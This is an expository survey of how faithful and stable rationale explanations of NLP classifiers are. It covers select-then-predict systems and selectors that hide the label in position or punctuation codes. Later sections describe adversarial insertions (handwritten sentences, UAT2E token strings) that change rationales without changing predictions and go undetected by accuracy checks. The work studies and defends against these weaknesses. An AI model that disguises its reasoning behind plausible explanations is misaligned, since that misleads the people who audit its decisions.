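For a post-hoc explanation, it helps to calculate the score separately for texts the classifier got right and texts it got wrong. Human highlights support the true label, so a faithful explanation of a mistake should usually match them less well, as "great cast" did in the negative review. In the clinical study, attention overlapped more with the highlights when the prediction was correct. If a method's token F1 is equally high on the classifier's mistakes, the method is probably finding evidence for the true label rather than explaining the classifier's prediction.

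## Faithfulness: whether the selected words are the reason

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* defines an explanation as faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that led a model to its prediction. It distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose a classifier has learned that short film reviews tend to be positive, and labels a review positive because it is short. The rationale "great cast" might convince readers, but it is unfaithful, because the classifier would have given the same label to a short review without those words.

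Nobody can look up a network's reasoning and compare it with a rationale, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. The same paper finds three assumptions behind their tests:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently, or if its explanation leads to a different decision from the model's.
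2. A model makes similar predictions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if its explanation changes while the text and the prediction stay nearly the same.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deletion tests such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness rely on this.

All three can fail. Two classifiers could give every review the same label even though one relies on "great" and the other on an exclamation mark that always appears with it. In "great cast, great script", the two "greats" do not contribute independently, since either one makes the other redundant.

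People can't reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. In the paper's hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the more sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning.

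The paper also argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is much smaller than the computation it describes, so it must leave out details that matter for some inputs. A critic can therefore find a counterexample to almost any method. It would be more useful to know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar texts. A method might be good enough for the sentiment of film reviews and still fail on question answering. The paper leaves open how to calculate the degree of faithfulness. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found that researchers still had no agreed way to measure faithfulness, so the results of different studies were often incompatible.

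### The argument from construction

Select-then-predict systems seem to make such measurement unnecessary. The argument for them has three steps:

1. The predictor receives only the rationale.
2. Therefore the unselected words cannot affect the predictor.
3. Therefore the rationale is the reason for the prediction.

The predictor receives only the rationale in FRESH, but it may not in PLMR, where the surviving vectors can contain information from the whole text. Even properly masked text, M ⊙ X, gives the predictor more than the selected words, because the gaps show where those words were in the text.

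If the predictor does receive only the rationale, the claim about unselected words is correct only for their direct effect on the predictor. The system's output is f(M(X) ⊙ X), where f is the predictor and M(X) is the mask the selector computes from the full text X. Any two texts that leave the same masked text after selection must get the same label, and no post-hoc method offers a guarantee of this kind. But the mask also depends on the unselected words, so if we change one of them, the selector may keep different words and the label may change too.

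Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, use a thought experiment to show why the conclusion doesn't follow. A selector runs an ordinary classifier, trained on full texts, and keeps the first word of the text if the output is positive, or the first two words if it is negative. A predictor then learns to reproduce the classifier's labels from the selected words, which it can do just by counting them. If the classifier labels both of the following reviews correctly, the rationale for the negative review "great cast, wasted on a dull script" is "great cast", and the rationale for the positive review "great cast, great script" is "great".

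This predictor receives only the selected words, and it is as accurate as the full-text classifier. Its rationales are extremely short, and they have the highest possible mutual information with the classifier's label because the number of selected words completely determines that label. Yet the words "great cast" are plainly not the reason the system labelled the review negative.

The problem is much harder to notice if the selector keeps the three most positive words when its classifier outputs "positive" and the three most negative words when it outputs "negative". These rationales look sensible, but an unexplained network still decides the label before any words are selected. A developer could even train a single network to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, and it would look like any other selector. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale explains a prediction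 only if we also understand how the selector chose it. They compare the rationale to the vector that reaches the last layer of an image classifier. That layer receives only the vector, just as the predictor receives only the rationale, but researchers don't usually treat the vector as an explanation because the network that computes it is a black box.

### Codes in trained systems

Joint training could produce a code like the one in the thought experiment without anyone designing it, because the loss rewards any selection from which the predictor can recover the label. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their simplest example, the selector keeps the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. They note that degeneration can happen only if the selector is powerful enough to predict the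 label accurately by itself.

They also describe a hypothetical selector that keeps a full stop in positive texts and a comma in negative ones, but they don't report measuring such a code. One of their trained selectors kept ". looks" and two separate instances of "no" from a negative review comparing a beer to swamp water, but one review isn't enough to show that the full stop was a signal.

Yu and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' design on passages about the appearance of beers and penalized rationales that contained more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The selector tended to keep color words. From a positive review that mentions a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it kept only "dark-brown/black color". Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used colors as a code, because most of these passages begin with the color, and it could use some colors to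 signal positive reviews and others to signal negative ones. Accuracy was 76.4% with the rationales and 82.3% with the full passages. However, drinkers may also prefer beers of certain colors, in which case the color words would be weak but genuine evidence.

A second experiment gives a clearer result. Yu and colleagues gave the selector an extra input, the label that a separate classifier predicted from the full text. They then trained another predictor on the words the selector left out. The table gives accuracy in percent for the appearance passages, with about eight words selected. A classifier given the full passages reached 87.1%.

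| Selection | From the rationale | From the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Selector that receives the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |

Removing the label-aware selector's words lowered accuracy less than removing random words, so the selected words apparently carried little of the evidence in the text. But the predictor was almost as accurate with those words as a classifier with the full passage. Both results are difficult to explain unless the selector was passing on the label it had received. The pattern was weaker on a task with 19 types of relation between two named things. Accuracy on the remaining words was 56.6% after removing the label-aware selector's words, 36.8% after removing those selected by Lei and colleagues' design, and 64.9% after removing random words. As a remedy, Yu and colleagues use an auxiliary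 predictor to train the selector to leave little evidence in the remaining words.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether the masks themselves encode a system's decision. They trained a recurrent network to predict the decision from the mask of zeros and ones alone. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent, with gaps for systems that they could not train successfully.

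| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues' design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | | 38.9 |

The masks often reveal something about the decision, but this doesn't prove that the predictors used that information. FRESH's selector and final predictor were not trained together, so they could not have developed a code. Its masks still allowed better-than-chance predictions, which suggests that part of the effect doesn't come from a code. For example, texts on different topics may differ in length, and a mask is as long as its text. The higher figures for the jointly trained systems on SST, AGNews and IMDB are more suggestive of a code.

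Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to predict the decisions from simple counts, including those of commas, full stops, dashes and capital letters. On IMDB, counts from the rationales of Lei and colleagues' design predicted its decisions with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the full texts. Selecting the rationale made these marks more informative than in the full reviews. This is closer to evidence for a punctuation code, although the effect is small and the counts also included the length of the rationale.

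### What people take a rationale to claim

A rationale can mislead even when the selector isn't using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews, and that replacing it with "Hawaii" would change the prediction to positive. If the selector was also trained on human highlights, it would avoid selecting "Iran", because people rarely give a country's name as a reason, and could select "disappointed". The predictor would correctly treat "disappointed" as a sign of a negative label, because the selector keeps that word only after "Iran" has led it to decide the review is negative. A user would think the model had understandably misread "disappointed" and would miss its prejudice against Iran.

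Jacovi and Goldberg think the ordinary definition of faithfulness is incomplete because it ignores what people take an explanation to claim. Some users might read a rationale as a summary of the important parts, selected before any decision, while others might read it as evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision that may have rested on more of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned if it accurately describes the causes of the decision and the system also behaves as users infer from it.

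The difference matters when somebody disputes a decision. They imagine two systems that label a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One shows only the word "nice", while the other shows a summary of the review's main points. A customer who suspects that the system ignored the product's sturdiness can't check this from "nice", because the selector may have considered sturdiness before choosing that word. The summary seems to allow a check, but only if the selector didn't make a hidden decision of its own. Joint training doesn't rule out such a decision, so the selected words aren't guaranteed to be either a summary or evidence.

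Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose reversing the order. A classifier first predicts a label from the full text. A selector then chooses a rationale, and the same classifier must give the same label to the rationale alone. Because the classifier has already made its decision, the selector can't influence it or reduce accuracy.

However, the check does not establish that the rationale was the reason for the label. If a classifier labels the film review negative because of "Iran", but would also label "disappointed" alone negative, the rationale "disappointed" passes. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the rationale may not include all the evidence and claim only that it supports the decision. Zheng and colleagues object that the check uses masked texts, on which a classifier can behave unpredictably. Jacovi and Goldberg reduce this risk by including randomly masked texts in training. Zheng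 and colleagues prefer to keep selection before prediction, with a selector that collects the evidence for every class impartially. To confirm that a selector does this, we would again have to understand how it works.

### A formal definition of encoding

In the examples of full stops, word counts and the choice of "disappointed", the selection is more informative than the selected words themselves. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define this as encoding, in terms of conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes if the label still depends on which positions the selector chose after accounting for the words at those positions.

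Suppose 80% of the reviews beginning with "great" are positive. If Zheng and colleagues' selector keeps only that word, and its classifier is always right, the probability of a positive label rises to 100%. The extra 20 percentage points come from the selector's choice. A selector that keeps the first word of every review encodes nothing about the label, because its choice never varies. Its rationales may still be useless, so avoiding encoding is not enough to make a good explanation.

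The definition is strict enough to cover selectors that few people would call deceptive. Suppose 100 reviews contain "great", of which 80 are positive and 20 negative. Fifteen of the negative ones also contain "dull", and none of the positive ones do. A sensible selector might keep "dull" wherever it occurs and "great" otherwise. It would then keep "great" in 85 reviews, of which 80, or 94%, are positive, compared with 80% of all 100 reviews. The difference comes from the absence of "dull", which the selector checked but the rationale doesn't show, so the selector encodes by this definition. Short rationales will often encode a little in this way, so the amount of encoding is probably more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

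An explanation that doesn't encode contains all the informative inputs that went into producing it, a valuable property that Puli and colleagues describe as "what you see is what you get". They prove that three existing scores do not reliably rank explanations that don't encode above those that do. The three are EVAL-X, the final classifier of FRESH when used as a test, and ROAR, the retraining procedure that Hooker and colleagues proposed. Puli and colleagues developed a fourth score, STRIPE-X, that ranks them correctly. They used it to test explanations that a large language model generated for the sentiment of film reviews, and found that the explanations encoded even though the model had been prompted to avoid encoding.

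### Possible remedies

One remedy is to make the selector too weak to predict the label, so that it can't pass the label on. It might assess each word separately, using a fixed list of words to keep, so that whether it keeps "great" depends only on "great". This rules out position codes and the choice of "disappointed" because of "Iran". It doesn't rule out what Jacovi and Goldberg call the default class, where the predictor outputs "positive" simply because the rationale contains no negative words, an absence that no highlighted word can show. A list is also a poor selector, because it can't handle negation or distinguish praise for a beer's color from praise for its smell. Making the selector better at handling context also makes it better at predicting the label. A partly weakened selector is only a partial remedy, because one that predicts the label correctly 70% of the time can still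 pass on its prediction.

Another approach is to withhold the predicted label from the selector. Yu and colleagues' results support this, since the label-aware selector produced the clearest signs of a code. But a selector that reads the full text can still infer the label, so withholding it removes only the easiest route to a code. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a stricter version, in which the selector is a true summarizer with no access to the classification task. Its training would not encourage a code for the label, but it could still omit words that matter for a particular task, which would reduce the predictor's accuracy. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model that worked this way. FRESH doesn't qualify, because its importance scores come from a classifier trained on the same labels.

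Post-hoc methods can have the same weakness if they calculate importance scores for one given label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) examines this problem as label leakage and evaluates the highest-scoring features with a separate model trained on masked inputs. Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X works similarly. Position codes and arbitrary punctuation codes score badly in such evaluations.

Independent judges can't detect a code made of words that are typical of the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* tests this with a scheme that selects the words most strongly associated with a classifier's predicted label. The scheme uses nothing else from the classifier, so it can't show how the classifier reached its decision. On movie reviews, EVAL-X predicted the label with 83.7% accuracy from ten selected tokens, and its accuracy stayed above the cutoff for detecting a code at every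 length from 10 to 100 tokens. The scheme closely resembles the disguised selector that Zheng and colleagues imagined. STRIPE-X addresses encoding more directly, but a selection that doesn't encode the label can still consist of words that the classifier ignores.

### When faithfulness tests disagree

Two tests can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful, even before they are implemented in code. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity applies to methods that give each word an importance score. In its simplest form, it compares each score with the drop in the classifier's output when only that word is removed, and averages the squared differences.

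Take a text of four words, A, B, C and D, to which a classifier gives a score of 20 for the predicted class. Removing one word lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. Keeping only two words gives these scores:

- A and B: 1
- B and C: 7
- C and D: 6
- A and D: 5

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the rationales "B C" and "C D" differently. Sufficiency subtracts the score of the kept words from the full score of 20, and lower is better. It is 20 − 7 = 13 for "B C" and 20 − 6 = 14 for "C D", so it favors "B C". Comprehensiveness subtracts the score of the remaining words after the rationale is removed, and higher is better. Removing "B C" leaves A and D, which gives 20 − 5 = 15, while removing "C D" leaves A and B, which gives 20 − 1 = 19, so it favors "C D". Both rankings are correct because "B C" supports the prediction slightly better by itself, but removing "C D"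 lowers the score more.

A third explanation brings in infidelity. Each rationale in the table consists of the two words with the highest importance scores.

| Importance of A, B, C, D | Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A B | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B C | 13 | 15 | 25.5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C D | 14 | 19 | 28 |

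The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing each word, so its infidelity is zero, yet its rationale is the worst of the three on both other measures. Removing A lowers the score more than removing any other word, but A and B contribute almost nothing without the rest. Shanklin and colleagues constructed these scores to prove that such reversals are possible, so the example doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

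They explain the disagreement by dividing a faithfulness test into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs we run the model on. The assessment defines what counts as a favorable response to each one. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number. For infidelity in the example, the comparisons are the four texts with one word missing, the assessment is the squared error of the predicted drop, and the aggregation is an average. Sufficiency uses a single comparison, the rationale alone, and its assessment is how much of the original score remains. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

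In their view, the tests disagree because a rationale can be interpreted in more than one way. Highlighting "B C" could mean that these words are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them, and each test assumes one of these meanings. They therefore think researchers should decide what the explanation is for before looking for the single most accurate test. This argument is persuasive for the tests they consider, but they include only tests that use a fixed model's outputs on chosen inputs. That excludes retraining methods such as ROAR and any inspection of the network's internal computation. Researchers who think faithfulness concerns those internal steps could accept all eight reconstructions and still reject the conclusion.

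Their case study shows how the purpose of an explanation can help determine which test to use. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score only when both are present, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries.

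Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. A test that changes one factor at a time seems better for an applicant who wants to find errors. But if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the test would show no effect for either.

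For select-then-predict systems, we must also choose whether to test the predictor alone or run the whole system again. Zheng and colleagues' word-counting predictor labels "great cast" negative every time, so it passes a sufficiency test. If we submit "great cast" to the whole system as a new text, its internal classifier will probably output "positive", the selector will keep only "great", and the label will change, revealing the code. The disguised selector would also pass this test, since three strongly negative words would probably get a negative label again. To detect it, we would have to change words outside the rationale and let the selector choose again. For example, replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label of a review whose rationale contained neither word.

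## Stability: whether the same words would be selected again

Replacing "film" with "movie" in a review shouldn't change its rationale, and neither should retraining the system from a different random seed. Stability is how little the rationale changes in such cases, and it comes in two kinds:

- Seed stability compares the rationales that two training runs select from the same text, when the runs differ only in their random seed.
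- Rewording stability compares the rationales that one trained system selects from a text and from a rewording that keeps its meaning and its predicted label.

The condition on the label matters because a different prediction would need a different explanation. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, define stability for algorithms that choose input variables, and their definition also includes robustness to a change in the training sample.

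### Measuring the overlap

A simple measure for both kinds is intersection over union, the number of words in both rationales divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose one run selects "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" from a beer review, and another selects "ruby red-amber color" and "relatively brilliant finish". They share three of nine words, so the intersection over union is 0.33. With five runs, we can average this value over all ten pairs of runs and all texts.

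Two rationales can also overlap by chance, especially if they cover much of a short text. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for this. The formula, as *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) gives it, is:

(o × t − k²) / (k × (t − k))

Here t is the number of words in the text, k the number in each rationale and o the number they share. The index is 1 for identical rationales and 0 when the overlap is k²/t words, the average for two random selections. For the two beer rationales, the index is 0.48 if the review has 145 words. If the text were only the eleven words quoted earlier, the index would be −0.10, because the rationales share three words, slightly fewer than the average for two random selections of six words from eleven.

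Papers on select-then-predict systems usually report the spread of token F1 over several seeds, which does not show whether the runs selected the same words. For example, if people highlight words 1 to 4 of a text, one run could select words 1, 2, 5 and 6, and another could select words 3, 4, 7 and 8. Both runs have a token F1 of 0.5, so the spread is zero, but the two selections share no words.

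If two runs both have a high token F1, their rationales must overlap. When the rationales and the highlights all have the same length, two runs with an F1 of 0.8 share at least 60% of their words, because each contains 80% of the same highlighted words. At 0.5 or below, they may share none. SPECTRA's worst and best runs on the beer reviews scored 0.56 and 0.68, so with equal lengths they could share as little as 24%. Similar scores therefore don't show that runs selected the same words, although a wide spread does show that their selections differ.

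### Retraining with a different seed

Most of the direct evidence on how random seeds affect stability concerns post-hoc explanations of ordinary classifiers. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reported that explanations from attention weights, gradients and LIME all changed after retraining with a new seed.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both twice on each of four datasets, changing only the initial weights of the layers on top of the pretrained network. They then took the top 25% of words from each explanation and calculated the intersection over union, using only texts to which both models gave the same label. For comparison, they also explained the first trained model after resetting its top layers to random values. The table gives the average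 overlap in percent over all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Two random selections of 25% of the words would overlap by about 14%.

| Explanation method | Two trained models | Trained model and reset model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) | 65 | 29 |

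The overlaps in the first column are well above chance, but the explanations still differ considerably. Two ten-word explanations with an overlap of 65% would share about eight words. The lowest overlap was 35%, for integrated gradients with RoBERTa on financial headlines.

The second column shows that some of this stability has little to do with the task. Plain gradients selected mostly the same words even after the reset removed what the top layers had learned. The overlap is probably due in part to the lower layers, which the reset left unchanged. SHAP was about as stable as the gradient methods between trained models but far more sensitive to the reset, so its stability is better evidence about what the classifiers had learned.

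Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained many more classifiers, 200 per task. The random seed controlled the order of the texts, the initial weights of the classification layer and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). They kept only models with statistically indistinguishable accuracy and texts that all of these models labelled the same way. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network until every word has a share. This method is deterministic, so any difference between two explanations of the same text comes from the models.

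The stability score is the correlation between one model's explanation and the average explanation of all the others. It is usually higher than the correlation between two individual models, because averaging removes most of the noise from one side. If each explanation is a shared pattern plus independent noise, the score is roughly the square root of the correlation between two models, so a score of 0.7 would mean a correlation of about 0.5.

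In the first task, Loncour and colleagues used ten-word sentences that contained "John" in one class and "James" in the other. The score was close to 1, and the explanations put nearly all the weight on the name. Shuffling the words lowered the score slightly. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models could still classify every sentence correctly, but the score for that class fell to about 0.7.

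Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks. Explanations were more stable for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts (99.8% accuracy) than for telling news from opinion in French articles (about 96%). They suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, although the articles were also more than twice as long and in another language.

*Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that 200 training runs on the same 8,000 texts produced equally accurate French classifiers with differing explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for near-optimal models relying on different input features. It distinguishes this from predictive multiplicity, where such models give different predictions.

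These results don't show how stable a jointly trained selector is. A new seed changes both the selector and the predictor, and either can adapt to changes in the other, so we might expect more variation than in an ordinary classifier. Researchers already train several seeds to report the spread of token F1, so to measure stability they would only need to keep the masks and compare them.

### Replacing one word

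Zheng and colleagues tested how stable the selection is when the text is reworded. They used two selectors trained on SST, a dataset of single sentences from movie reviews labeled with five sentiment classes. The selectors were HardKuma, which they call the continuous relaxation model, and Lei and colleagues' design, trained by policy gradient. HardKuma selected 24.9% of the words and was 47.3% accurate, while the policy-gradient model selected 23.1% and was 43.3% accurate.

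Each rewording replaced one noun, verb or adjective. BERT proposed 30 words that would fit the gap, and WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, supplied synonyms. Zheng and colleagues used BERT's highest-ranked word that was also a synonym, and skipped the original word if there was none. For example, they replaced "piece" with "slice" in "a pleasurably jacked-up piece of action moviemaking". Five graduate students checked 100 rewordings and judged that 91 kept the same sentiment. For all 91, they thought the original rationale still supported the prediction.

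Zheng and colleagues then counted how many words entered or left the rationale, using only rewordings that kept the predicted label.

| | HardKuma | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Selection changed | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| One word changed | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Two words changed | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Three or more changed | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Share of changes at the replaced word | 29.6% | 78.3% |

Most changes were small. A five-word rationale that loses one word still has an intersection over union of 0.8 with the original. When the replaced word itself enters or leaves the rationale, the selector may just treat the synonym as weaker or stronger evidence. Changes to other words, shown in the last row, are more worrying. They made up about 70% of HardKuma's changes and were often five or more positions from the replaced word. HardKuma averaged about 0.30 of these changes per rewording, compared with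 0.05 for the policy-gradient model, so HardKuma was much less predictable despite being more accurate.

The changes were spread over many sentences and occurred at all positions. Zheng and colleagues also report that adjectives and adverbs were relatively stable. For the policy-gradient model, adverbs made up 12.9% of the selected words but only 2.4% of the changes. However, the procedure never replaced an adverb, and most of this model's changes occurred at the replaced word, so the selection of adverbs had little opportunity to change.

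Some rewordings were also ungrammatical. The published examples of changed selections include "this road movie give you emotional whiplash" and "have often dealt with" after the singular subject Errol Morris. The grammatical error, rather than the synonym, might have changed the selection, so the figures may overstate how often a natural rewording changes the rationale.

In a user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten real examples of selections before and after a rewording. They then answered 20 questions, each asking them to identify the real one of two pairs of selections for the same sentence and its rewording. They were right in 45 of 80 answers. Guessing would give 40 on average, and at least 45 about 16% of the time. The students may still have a slight ability to predict the selector, since 80 answers are too few to rule out a true success rate of about 60%. Even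 60% would be poor for people with this training, which supports Zheng and colleagues' argument that we can't treat a rationale as an explanation without understanding how the selector chose it.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a HardKuma selector to keep 20% of the words in sentences from the two-class version of SST. Unlike Zheng and colleagues, they then searched for synonyms that would change the selection as much as possible without changing the label. When they replaced 10% of the words, the average F1 between the old and new selections was 0.32, even though they counted a synonym as the same word. In 31.8% of the sentences, the two selections had no word in common. When they replaced 20%, F1 fell to 0.18 and the share of sentences with no word in common rose to 50.5%. Two random selections of 20% of the words would have an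 F1 of about 0.20, so the search could remove practically all the agreement beyond chance.

### Inserting text to divert the selector

An attacker can also add text without changing the original words. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, inserted a sentence such as "The tea looks horrible" into positive beer reviews. The added sentence doesn't change the reviewer's opinion of the beer, so a good selector should leave it out of the rationale. They measured the attack capture rate, the share of the inserted text that the selector includes.

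They tested SPECTRA, VIB (a selector that keeps the highest-scoring words) and a BERT classifier that reads the full text. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the insertion, for beer appearance and hotel cleanliness.

| System | Beer | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 93.8 → 59.5 | 99.5 → 79.3 |
| VIB | 93.8 → 88.0 | 94.0 → 59.3 |
| SPECTRA | 95.4 → 89.7 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Selecting a rationale made predictions more robust to added sentences on beer reviews but less robust on hotel reviews. Much of the difference comes from how often the selector chose words from the added sentence. When Chen and colleagues added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to hotel reviews, VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so 50% of the time. In beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" in an added sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The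 hotel selector had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described.

The sentence's position also affected performance. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, VIB's answer F1 fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

Training on human highlights raised token F1 but made the selector easier to divert. On MultiRC, it raised VIB's capture rate from 35.8% to 58.7%. Chen and colleagues had more success inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalizing the selector for choosing them. On FEVER, this raised VIB's accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%, even though the attack sentences were quite unlike the Wikipedia ones.

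Many of these attacks change the prediction, so they test more than stability. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) searched for insertions that change the rationale without changing the prediction. Their method, UAT2E, uses the system's gradients to find five groups of five tokens that work on a whole dataset. The table compares how these tokens and handwritten sentences like those of Chen and colleagues affect SPECTRA on beer reviews. The last three rows cover only reviews whose predicted label stayed the same.

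| | UAT2E | Handwritten sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% → 91.1% | 91.1% → 76.9% |
| Overlap with human highlights | 38.6% → 26.9% | 38.3% → 37.0% |
| Inserted tokens selected | 51.1% | 14.9% |
| Overlap with the original rationale | 58.5% | 83.3% |

Monitoring accuracy alone would not detect UAT2E's attack. In the second column, the rationales changed noticeably, but their overlap with human highlights hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that measuring this overlap may not reveal a shift in the rationale.

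Five selectors showed similar weaknesses on five datasets. The attack often pushed the selector toward punctuation, or toward words that only correlate with the label. Using BERT or training on human highlights didn't prevent this, and neither did adversarial training that protects the prediction.

The insertions are mostly strings such as "however though neither fact first", and they make up about 15% of an average beer review. They are worst cases, found with full access to the model, and they give little evidence of how a selector behaves on ordinary rewordings. Insertions found on one system still affected others, but less strongly.

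### A score that compares different texts

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an Explanation Stability Score. Each text gets a vector with one SHAP value per token. The score is the cosine similarity between two texts' vectors, averaged over all pairs of texts with the same label. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

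To test the effect of rewording, the researchers replaced words with WordNet synonyms, each with a probability of 20%, and recalculated the score. On the SST test sentences, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT and from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it fell from 0.0061 to 0.0053. The researchers report that the fall for BERT is statistically significant (p = 0.021) and interpret it as reduced stability.

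The score compares different texts, so it doesn't measure stability in either of the senses above. It also matches weights by position. A classifier might rely on "great" to label both "great cast" and "a film with great music" as positive, but "great" is the first word of one and the fourth of the other, so vectors that put all their weight on it have a cosine similarity of 0. For "great cast" and "superb script", vectors with all their weight on the first word have a similarity of 1, although the texts share no words. Matching weights by vocabulary instead would only measure whether different reviews praise films in the same words.

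Another problem with the rewording test is that it compares the reworded texts with one another, not with their originals. Suppose the explanations of two texts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rewording swaps them. Both explanations have changed completely, but the score is 0 before and after.

*Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) describes a way to test stability measures on cases with known answers. A perfect explanation of a transparent model, such as a decision tree, should count as stable, and random explanations should count as unstable. Sakib and colleagues' score would correctly rate random explanations as unstable, since random vectors have an average cosine similarity of about 0. But it would also rate the perfect explanation as unstable for a classifier that looks only for "great", because the explanation's weight would move whenever that word changed position. An explanation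 that always put all its weight on the first word would get a perfect score.

The model comparison is also doubtful. Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations are more robust to paraphrasing, but its score on the SST test sentences fell by 13%, nearly the same as the 14% for BERT. DistilBERT's absolute fall looks small only because its score was already close to zero. The paraphrasing procedure replaces words one for one, so comparing each text with its own rewording would be an easy fix.

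### Does instability show unfaithfulness?

Many researchers treat an unstable explanation as an unfaithful one. They assume, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* points out, that the same predictions come from the same reasoning. Under that assumption, explanations that differ can't all be right. The 2025 survey *Towards Transparent AI* still presents consistency across models and across altered inputs as a sign of faithfulness.

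Ju and colleagues object that the reasoning may have changed. Their experiment is good evidence for this, because their predictor receives only the selected words. When two selections share no words, the predictor must have based the same label on different words, and a faithful explanation has to change too. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning is unchanged, since with two possible labels even random reasoning would give the same one half the time. The same objection applies to retraining.

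The argument can fail even if the model hasn't changed, because a text may contain several sufficient subsets. For "great cast, great script", one run of a post-hoc method might return the first "great" and another the second. The two explanations don't overlap, but both correctly identify a sufficient word. Zafar and colleagues also suggest redundancy as a possible cause of the disagreement they measured.

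Instability can still be a useful warning. In Loncour and colleagues' experiment, explanations became less stable when the real reason was the absence of "John", which no highlighted word can show. The method had to spread its scores over irrelevant words, and the spread differed between models. But the stability score was still fairly high, at 0.7, and we only know the explanations were poor because the experimenters had designed the task.

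Some further tests can help separate these causes. For a post-hoc method that uses random sampling, we can first explain the same model and text several times. *More Than Words* (2021) does this and takes the median overlap between runs. The model doesn't change between runs, so if the method estimates a quantity with one correct value, such as a Shapley value, the variation is estimation error.

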